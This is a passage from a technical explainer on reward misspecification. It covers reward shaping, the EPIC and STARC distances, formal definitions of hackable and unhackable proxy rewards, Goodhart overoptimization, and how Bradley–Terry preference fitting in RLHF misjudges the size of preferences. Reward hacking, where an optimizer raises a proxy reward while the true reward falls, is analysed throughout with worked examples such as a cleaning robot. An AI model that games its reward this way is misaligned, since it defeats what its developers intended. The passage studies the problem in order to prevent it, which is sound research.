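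E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The optimal actions reach the chosen value, and the others can fall short of it by any amount.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows the danger with a small example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system behaves perfectly while A is available, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

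Incomplete optimization can cause the same harm without any change in the environment. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 10, 0 and 9. A base policy that chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has an expected true reward of 8.2 and proxy reward of 1.9. If training stops at probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the expected proxy reward rises to 9.2, but the true reward falls to 2. Training to the end would have raised the true reward to 10. Since practical algorithms often fail to find the best policy, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy order.

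### What behavior and comparisons reveal about a reward

Developers often learn a reward function from data, such as demonstrations by an expert. If two reward functions would produce the same data, no amount of it can tell them apart, so the reward is only partially identifiable. This is harmless if the two also agree on whatever the developer wants to compute. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out the changes that leave various objects the same:

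| Object | Reward changes that leave it the same |
| --- | --- |
| Q-function: the expected return after each action in each state | Redistribution |
| Softmax policy | Redistribution, shaping |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole courses of events | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, positive scaling |
| Comparisons of whole courses of events, with softmax noise | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states |
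| Comparisons of whole courses of events, without noise | At least the same shaping and positive scaling |
| Set of optimal policies | Every change in the optimality-preserving class |

A softmax policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the optimal Q-function and β sets how strongly the policy favors better actions. Shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same Φ(s), so the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the probabilities. Scaling the reward changes the gaps and therefore the probabilities. With β = 1, an action whose Q-value is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as the other action, and doubling the reward raises that ratio to about 7.4.

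Redistributing reward across next states can change preferences between lotteries, but it never changes the order of policies. For example, a lottery that gives next state X for certain is worth 2 under the rewards (2, 0) and 1 under (1, 1). No policy can produce that lottery when the environment makes the two next states equally likely.

When a reward is learned from demonstrations, unlimited data from a softmax demonstrator determine the policy order in the environment where the data were collected, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Data from an optimal demonstrator determine the optimal policies but usually not the rest of the order. Both guarantees require the learner to model the demonstrator correctly. A learner that assumes a softmax policy still gets the policy order right if its β is wrong, but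 no other error in the model is guaranteed to be harmless, and people are unlikely to fit the softmax formula that closely.

### When the environment changes

Two reward functions that rank every policy the same way in one environment can rank them differently in another. Suppose the true reward for an action is 2 if X follows and 0 if Y follows, while the proxy reward is 1 in both cases. A safe alternative earns 0.7 under both reward functions. If X and Y are equally likely, both functions rank the action above the alternative, 1 to 0.7. If the probability of X drops to 0.2, the action's average true reward falls to 0.4, but its proxy reward remains 1. An optimizer using the proxy keeps choosing the action and earns, on average, 0.3 less true reward each time than it would from the alternative.

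The error can be far larger. A proxy of 51 for X and −49 for Y also averages 1 at even odds, but it averages −29 when X has probability 0.2. If the proxy gives 1,501 for X and −1,499 for Y, lowering the probability of X from 0.5 to just 0.49 also brings the average down to −29. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function equivalent to the true one in the first can have any average in the second.

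This result is about guarantees, and a learning method that favors moderate values would probably not produce rewards like 1,501 and −1,499. The result also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution alone is impossible, but it can still be combined with shaping, and that combination still depends on the transition probabilities.

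Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble, because shaping cancels out only for the γ used to construct it. The robot's shaped reward of 1 at the dock, 3 for the drive and 0 in the field matched the true reward at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.8, always staying is worth 5 under both rewards, but leaving at once is worth 12 under the true reward and only 3 under the shaped one, so the shaped reward wrongly favors staying. This matters in practice because, as Skalse and Abate observe, developers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Changing the distribution of starting states never breaks the equivalence, provided that every state remains reachable.

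### Measuring the distance from equivalence

A learned proxy will rarely be exactly equivalent to the true reward, so researchers want to measure how far off it is. Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't show how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves the policy order the same. If a reward's values are all close to zero, negating it reverses the order even though the values barely change.

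Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which has two stages. The first removes shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn from fixed distributions that ignore the environment's dynamics. Raising Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises −E[R(s, A, S′)] by the same amount, so the potential cancels. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect anticorrelation.

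Regret, the true return lost by using the proxy's optimal policy instead of the true reward's, is at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance. Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward, and K grows when the distance gives too little weight to transitions that the optimal policies make. Regret therefore goes to zero as the distance does, but the multiplier is large. With 10 states, 4 actions, uniform weights and γ = 0.9, K can be as high as 400, which makes the multiplier 64,000‖R‖₂.

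EPIC's independence from the environment has drawn two criticisms. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate, and proposes DARD, a distance that takes the dynamics into account. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC doesn't remove redistribution, so it can be positive for two reward functions with the same policy order. Treating (2, 0) and (1, 1) as different is still useful when the odds may shift, though it is a false alarm if they stay even.

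STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances for a fixed environment. Each is computed in three steps:

1. Replace the reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide by a measure of size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step is to choose any policy and compute how much better or worse each action is than following that policy. If the policy keeps the robot at the dock, the true reward becomes 0 for staying, 0 − 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 1 for the drive and 0 in the field. The shaped reward becomes 0 for staying, 3 − 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 for the drive and 0 in the field, so the distance between them is zero.

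For each reward function, expected return rises fastest in a particular direction across the polytope of visit counts. STARC distances between two reward functions are equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between their directions.

Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds in *STARC*. The first says that if policy π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under the proxy R₂, the loss in true return is limited:

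J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The constant U doesn't depend on the two reward functions. Under the second bound, the loss for some such pair of policies is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), where L is another positive constant. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the policy orders agree, and any other distance with both kinds of bound equals STARC up to constant factors.

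The three outcomes with true rewards 0, 6 and 10 show how this works when a policy is just a mixture of outcomes. Here the standard representative is the reward minus its mean. The table rescales each representative to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them:

| Proxy rewards | STARC distance | Largest possible loss, as a share of the true range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 6, 10 | 0 | 0% |
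| 0, 5, 10 | 0.06 | 10% |
| 0, 3, 10 | 0.17 | 30% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.27 | 50% |

All four proxies rank the outcomes correctly, so pairwise accuracy is 100% in every row. In the third row, the proxy assigns the same expected reward to the middle outcome as to a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. Switching from the middle outcome to the gamble lowers the expected true reward by 3 out of a possible 10.

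The upper bound is an unusually general safety guarantee because it applies to every base policy and every optimizer that doesn't lower the expected proxy reward. The lower bound shows that a harmful move exists whenever the distance is positive, but a particular optimizer starting from a particular base policy may never make it. The guarantee also doesn't carry over when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate show that any change in transition probabilities, however small, can put two previously equivalent reward functions at the maximum distance of 1 in their version of STARC. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

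Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the regret of optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The distance is harder to measure in larger environments, because it has to be estimated from samples. For a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, the estimated distance between the original reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the real distance is zero. The estimated distance from the original was 1.26 for a reward that also favored a second target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the original. The four estimates were in the expected order, but they were too high to give a useful limit on the loss.

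## Why ruling out every reversed ranking is so demanding

For most sets of policies, requiring that a proxy never rank two policies the wrong way round is no easier to meet than requiring that it be equivalent to the true reward. An equivalent proxy reproduces every distinction the true reward makes between policies. The first requirement is looser because it allows the proxy to treat some policies as equal when they are not.

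### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Whether this holds depends on the environment and on which policies are under consideration. The definition covers every pair because nobody can predict well which policies training will pass through, and a better optimizer can suddenly find quite different behavior.

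A pair of rewards can be unhackable even if one ranks two policies equal and the other ranks them strictly. A constant reward is unhackable with every other reward because it ranks all policies equal. The interesting cases are unhackable pairs in which neither reward is constant and the policy orders differ.

A simplification is a special case in which the proxy keeps every tie in the true reward, reverses no strict ranking, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. Ordinary functions can be related in this way. Skalse's later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives the example of tanh(x), which rises everywhere, and ReLU(x), which is 0 for negative *x* and equal to *x* otherwise. ReLU makes all negative numbers tie but never reverses the order given by tanh.

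The 2022 paper illustrates the definitions with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy gives 1 for each room. The true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom, and either 2 or 3 for the kitchen.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True reward, kitchen worth 2 | True reward, kitchen worth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
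| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, cleaning more rooms is always better, so the proxy and the true reward are unhackable. The proxy is also a simplification, because it only adds ties to the true reward's ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms (3 against 2.5), but the proxy ranks it lower (1 against 2). The proxy becomes hackable once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5.

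Leaving rooms out of the proxy can also make it hackable, but doesn't always. Suppose all three rooms are truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, though it isn't a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the equally valuable kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, however, it is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much.

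### Mixing policies turns ties into reversals

Even with the kitchen worth 2, the proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected proxy reward is 1.2 and its expected true reward is 1.8. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

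The same trick works in general, and it is easiest to see for non-stationary policies, which can base their actions on everything that has happened so far. Such a policy can in effect flip a coin at the start and follow one of two plans from then on. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant across policies.

1. Some policy is best under both rewards. If there were none, the best policy for each reward would be strictly better than the other's under that reward, which is a reversal. For the same reason, some policy is worst under both.
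2. Rescale both rewards so that this worst policy has value 0 and this best policy has value 1. A policy that follows the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise then has value λ under both rewards.
3. Take any other policy, and let its value be α under the first reward and β under the second. If α and β differ, a mixture with λ halfway between them ranks above the policy under one reward and below it under the other. Since the rewards are unhackable, α must equal β.

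Every policy therefore has the same rescaled value under both rewards, so both rewards rank the policies in the same order. For the robot, cleaning only the kitchen has a rescaled true value of 2/4.5, or about 0.44, and a rescaled proxy value of 1/3. The mixture with λ = 0.4 falls between these two values.

A stationary policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so it can't flip a coin at the start and follow the result throughout. In a hallway, a mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" picks one direction and keeps to it, while a policy that averages their action probabilities picks again at every step. But for any such mixture, some stationary policy has the same visit counts, so the conclusion also holds for the set of all stationary policies.

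### Small regions of policies

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers much smaller sets. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that one's. On any such set, two unhackable rewards that are not constant must rank all the policies the same way.

The proof begins with visit counts. Every policy in an open subset takes every action with positive probability, so it reaches every state. Dividing the count for an action in a state by the total count for that state recovers the policy, so different policies have different counts. Small changes to the policy can therefore move the counts in every direction the environment allows.

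Let *a* and *b* be the directions in which the two expected returns rise fastest as the counts change, written as vectors of length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. Now move the counts a short distance along *a* − *b*. The two returns change in proportion to

a · (a − b) = 1 − cos θ and b · (a − b) = cos θ − 1.

If θ is not zero, the first return rises while the second falls, so the rewards are hackable. If θ is zero, both returns rise in the same direction. This direction is the same everywhere because expected return is linear in the counts, so the two rewards agree on the whole set, not only within the open subset.

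*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof of the theorem by comparing gradients, and extends it to world models, which are learned predictions of how an environment responds to actions. On the same kinds of policy sets, a world model that doesn't rank policies exactly as the real environment does must reverse the ranking of at least one pair, unless all policies are equally good under the model or in the real environment.

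The theorem still applies when we exclude the bad or erratic policies that an optimizer might be expected to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider policies whose expected return is within ε of the best, and policies that choose one action in each state with probability at least δ, where δ is below 1. Both sets contain open subsets, which is enough for the theorem to apply.

In the robot example, a reversal can occur among good policies. Suppose the kitchen is worth 2 in true reward, and two policies clean the whole house except that the first skips the attic 20% of the time and the second skips the kitchen 15% of the time. The second has the higher proxy reward, 2.85 against 2.8, but the lower true reward, 4.2 against 4.3. Dividing both skip rates by 100 brings the policies closer to perfect and shrinks the difference in true reward to 0.001, but the ranking is still reversed.

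According to *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, the theorem also applies to policies close to a given base policy. Keeping an optimizer near its base policy can limit the damage from a reversal, but it can't make the proxy unhackable.

### Finite sets of policies

Deterministic policies always take the same action in a given state, so there are only finitely many of them. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of policies, every true reward has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

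To find one, start with a copy of the true reward and change it gradually into its negative. Along the way, some strictly ranked policies must swap places, and because expected returns change continuously, they tie before they do. At the first such tie, no ranking has been reversed yet. For example, take true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2 for the three rooms and slowly raise the kitchen's reward in the proxy. The proxy is still unhackable at 2.5, where the kitchen ties with the attic and bedroom together, but it is hackable at 2.6.

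The path also has to avoid rewards that tie all the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this is possible only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original theorem. If they do, as with the robot that could only stay at its dock or drive to a field, any reward that ties two policies with different counts ties them all. A set of two policies always fails the condition.

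Skalse is pessimistic about using the finite result in practice, because the proxies it provides may differ only slightly from the true reward. Training that gradually adjusts action probabilities also moves outside the set of deterministic policies almost immediately.

A simplification must meet a further condition, because it has to keep all the ties in the true reward. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ. Let D′ be the number of independent directions among the differences between policies that the true reward ties. A non-constant simplification exists if and only if

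D′ ≤ D − 2.

A proxy that keeps the existing ties can vary in D − D′ dimensions. If D − D′ is one, every such proxy is a multiple of the true reward, so it gives the same order, the opposite order or a tie between all policies. If D − D′ is at least two, the true reward can be changed gradually into its negative without breaking an existing tie or tying all the policies, and the first new tie along the way gives a simplification. The published condition calculates D from the visit-count vectors themselves instead of the differences between them, which makes D too large by one and would wrongly allow a simplification on a set of two policies.

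Skalse and colleagues work through an environment with two states, 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 0, action 1 leads to state 1, each state is equally likely at the start, and γ is 0.5. The four deterministic policies can be called "go to 0", "go to 1", "stay" and "switch". There are 24 strict orders of four policies, but reward functions can represent only 12 of them. The visit counts show why, because every reward function satisfies

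J(go to 0) + J(go to 1) = 1.5 J(stay) + 0.5 J(switch).

So no reward function can, for example, rank both "go" policies above both of the others. The equation also means that the four policies' counts lie in a plane, so D is 2 and the policy order depends only on the reward's direction within that plane. As this direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice. These 12 ties divide the circle into 12 stretches, each with one strict order.

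Each strict order has two non-constant simplifications, one at each end of its stretch. For example, one order ranks the policies, from lowest to highest, as "go to 0", "stay", "go to 1" and "switch". A reward function can tie the lowest two, with values such as 1, 1, 3 and 5, or the highest two, but tying the middle two forces all four to be equal. If the true reward already has one of the two possible ties, D′ is 1 and no further simplification is possible.

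A proxy may or may not be hackable on an infinite set without an open subset. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 6 and 10 and proxy rewards of 0, 0 and 10. If the system can choose only the best outcome or some mixture of the other two, the proxy is a simplification. Adding a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst makes it hackable. The gamble scores 3 under both rewards, while the middle outcome scores 0 under the proxy and 6 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these options in opposite orders.

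### From a possible reversal to an actual loss

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. But the theorem proves only that two misranked policies exist. An optimizer may never move from the better one to the worse one, and the loss may be negligible if it does. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

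The cleaning robot's proxy reward is hackable but may do no harm. With the kitchen worth 3, the proxy reverses only one of the 28 pairs of deterministic policies. Cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards, and an optimizer that makes the robot more likely to clean each room raises the true reward at every step.

The reversal matters when the robot has to choose between rooms. Suppose it only has time to clean either the kitchen or both the attic and bedroom, and it starts with a one-third probability of
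choosing each of these options and a one-third probability of doing nothing. Steepest ascent, which changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, first moves probability from doing nothing to cleaning the attic and bedroom. Once the robot is never idle, the proxy can rise further only if the robot cleans the kitchen less often.

| Stage | Nothing | Kitchen | Attic and bedroom | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
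| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Never idle | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| Proxy maximized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains overoptimization geometrically. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards' directions is below 90 degrees and the initial policy lies inside the polytope of visit counts, steepest ascent on the proxy raises the true reward at first. When the ascent reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

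The angle also limits which policy changes can do harm. If the angle is at most θ, a change can lower the true return only if the proxy's gain per unit of distance between visit counts is below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. In the example, θ is about 39 degrees, so the threshold is 63% of the fastest rate. The proxy rises at the full rate in the first stage, so that stage can't lower the true return. In the second stage it rises at half that rate, which is below the threshold, and the true return falls. Karwowski and colleagues use the threshold to decide when to stop training.

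They also measured how often harm occurs, in grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They built proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward and optimized them with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. A blend with a random reward almost never preserves the whole policy order, so nearly all of these proxies must have been hackable, but about four in five caused no such drop.

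That rate is weak evidence about the proxies developers use, because these rewards were random and the environments were small. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### Allowing small or unlikely reversals

Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to relax their definition. An approximate version would count a reversal only if the two policies' true returns differ by more than some ε. A probabilistic version would consider how many policies the proxy misorders, and would require assuming how likely the optimizer is to encounter each one. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little if the proxy undervalues that outcome. Simple behaviors with high true reward and low proxy reward are more worrying, because they can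 appear early in training and make the proxy look trustworthy before further optimization drives the true reward down.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops an approximate version for world models. It counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε in both the model and the real environment, in opposite directions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than δ in total variation, meaning that it misjudges the probability of any set of next states by at most δ. With *h* = 1/(1 − γ), no reversal can then exceed

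h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.83 when returns range from 0 to 10. For γ = 0.99, it is 49.7 when returns range from 0 to 100, which is too loose to be much use.

A similar argument works for proxy rewards. If the proxy is within *c* of the true reward at every step, each policy's two returns differ by at most c/(1 − γ). If the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gap between those policies is therefore at most c/(1 − γ) under at least one of the rewards. With *c* = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is arbitrarily far from the true reward in some states, so no useful *c* exists.

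Laidlaw and colleagues call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and argue that a usable definition should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, and specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. They require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and they set the threshold at the base policy's true return. The correlation weights behavior by its probability under the base policy, so rare behavior has little effect on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition, which compares only one pair of policies.

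### Whether a good result requires full agreement

Full agreement on the policy order is necessary to guarantee that no optimizer, whatever policy it starts from, can raise a non-constant proxy while lowering the true reward. If even one pair of policies is reversed, an optimizer can start from the one with the higher true reward and move to the other, raising the proxy while lowering the true reward.

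If an optimizer always finds the proxy's best policy, the proxy and the true reward only need to agree on which policy is best. For example, Skalse and colleagues show that any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of 0 for each action it would take and −1 for every other action. If that policy is also the best one under the true reward, fully optimizing this proxy gives the best possible result, however badly it ranks the other policies.

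The result also depends on where optimization starts. If the robot with limited time starts by choosing each of its three options with equal probability, maximizing the hackable proxy raises its expected true reward from 1.83 to 2.5. If it starts by always cleaning the kitchen, maximizing the same proxy lowers that reward from 3 to 2.5.

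## What pairwise comparisons reveal about the size of preferences

Developers often build a language model's proxy reward from human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, so each label records which response they preferred but not by how much. Expected reward depends on the size of these preferences, so developers have to infer it, usually from how often people pick one response over the other.

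### The Bradley–Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to such comparisons and then trains the language model to raise its score. The usual link between choices and rewards is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that someone prefers response A to response B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Solving for the rewards gives

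r(A) − r(B) = ln [P / (1 − P)],

which is the log odds of the choice. If people pick A half the time, the gap is 0. At 75% it is 1.1, at 90% it is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6.

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Training minimizes the sum of ln(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) over all comparisons. Only differences in reward matter, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss. The constant can differ between prompts, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts.

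This freedom is harmless because it does not change how the reward function ranks language models. Whitfill and Slocum prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that two reward functions rank all language models the same way exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive factor shared by all prompts, plus a constant that can vary between prompts.

The Bradley–Terry model measures the reward gap between two responses by how often people pick the better one. A gap of 1 means they pick it about 73% of the time. Using the model therefore means assuming that people often overlook trivial differences and seldom overlook large ones. Whitfill and Slocum object that some trivial differences are obvious. For example, the responses in one pair may differ only by a glaring spelling mistake, and those in another by dangerously wrong medical advice. If annotators catch each mistake 99% of the time,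 both pairs get a gap of 4.6. If they catch both every time, the data put no upper limit on either gap, and the fitted values depend on when training stops and how the reward model generalizes.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that sees only which response is better on each prompt can pick a developer's favorite language model from every possible set of models. The theorem assumes a single developer whose preferences between whole models satisfy the four axioms behind expected utility.

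The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better response to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers Model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers Model 2. They agree about which response is better on each prompt, so they supply identical comparisons. The algorithm therefore returns the same model to both, and one developer gets the model they don't prefer.

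Counting wins can rank a much worse model first. Suppose Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, a gain of 100, and Model B has better wording on two other prompts, a gain of 0.2 on each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but its total gain is 0.4, compared with 100 for Model A.

Training improves results on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum ran direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began. Noisy labels may explain some of the increases, and the losses alone can't show whether the gains elsewhere were worth more.

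To measure the size of preferences directly, five annotators were asked the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Fitting rewards to these amounts and maximizing the average reward always selects the developer's favorite model if the amounts are accurate and cover every pair of responses, and if value is linear in money.

The dataset has over 25,000 judgments. One annotator gave a high value, 6.34, to replacing a bare spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures. A more formal answer to a question about the nuclear family got only 0.13. Annotators took roughly 6–10% longer to give an amount than to pick a response. However, nobody actually paid, each training item had only one annotator, and annotators agreed only about 67% of the time on a small separate set.

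Whitfill and Slocum then trained models with CDPO, a variant of DPO that fits the stated amounts. Its squared error in predicting held-out amounts was 55.92% lower than DPO's, so the amounts contain a learnable signal that DPO did not get from the comparisons. But CDPO had an advantage in this test because it trained on the same kind of label, and the test can't show that the amounts measure the true reward.

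A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. This test is the best evidence that the amounts help, though the researchers chose its design after trying several in a pilot, which may have inflated the result. In a simulation with exact reward gaps as labels, CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's.

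Full training on the human data gave smaller gains:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred response, all held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that annotators valued most and worse on matters of style, which is the trade-off the stated amounts were supposed to produce. It did not get noticeably more pairs right overall.

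A cheaper option is to have annotators also label responses as good, normal or bad, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does. These labels put responses to different prompts in a common order, but they don't measure how much better a good response is than a normal one.

### When noise in choices reveals sizes

The two-prompt proof assumes that every label correctly records the better response. Real annotators make errors, and *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that these errors carry information about the size of preferences. Larger differences in value push choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so a reward model that predicts the probabilities correctly must also learn the differences. Skalse and colleagues confirm this for softmax noise, the kind in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it doesn't hold for many other kinds of noise.

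Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. But a reward model can pool similar pairs, which weakens this objection. They also found that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, which they think Bradley–Terry requires. But the formula restricts only the noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, and the reward gap can vary in any way from pair to pair.

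A more serious problem is that noise can vary in strength. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds of a choice as

log odds = β × (true reward gap),

where β measures how much attention the annotator gives to the relevant difference. (The full model also allows for habits, such as favoring the first response shown.) An even split can mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that they differ greatly in a way that is hard to notice. If β is the same for every comparison, the fitted rewards are just the true rewards in another unit.

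If β varies between prompts, the fitted rewards can get the trade-offs wrong. Suppose a medical correction has a true gap of 10 but is hard to notice, with β = 0.1, and a style improvement has a true gap of 2 with β = 1. People pick the medical correction 73% of the time and the style improvement 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits these frequencies perfectly with gaps of 1 and 2, which makes the style improvement's gap twice as large as the medical correction's, when it is really one fifth as large.

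More comparisons don't separate β from the gap, because the frequencies depend only on their product. The economics paper *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models people as receiving noisy signals only about which option is better. In that model, errors depend on how hard the trade-off is to judge.

When β varies within a prompt, the fitted reward can even get the order of responses wrong. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If β takes certain values for the three pairs, people pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. People usually pick the better response in each pair, but if the three pairs are equally common, the fitted reward ranks B first.

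The reason is a theorem that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace to Zermelo. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the other candidates, which voting theorists call the Borda score. At the best fit, changing one response's reward can't improve the likelihood, so its predicted average win rate must equal the observed one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate. In the example, A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so B gets the higher reward.

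Inconsistent log odds can reveal this kind of failure. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds of A over C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Here they should be 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, which means a 92% win rate for A over C instead of 60%.

Xing ran a test of this kind on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The violation is statistically clear but small, and pooling different voters and prompts could have produced it without any differences in attention. Such a test also can't detect the problem in the medical example, because no comparison links the two prompts.

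Even when noise is uniform, comparisons reveal little about the size of very large gaps. With β = 1, people make one error in 10,000 choices when the gap is 9.2 and one in a million when it is 13.8, so 1,000 comparisons would probably contain no errors in either case. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also reduce several annotators' votes to the majority choice before fitting, which discards the frequencies.

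Choice frequencies are therefore a good way to estimate the size of preferences only if the noise in people's choices has a known form and the same strength across pairs and prompts, and people err often enough for the errors to be counted.

### Pooling people with different preferences

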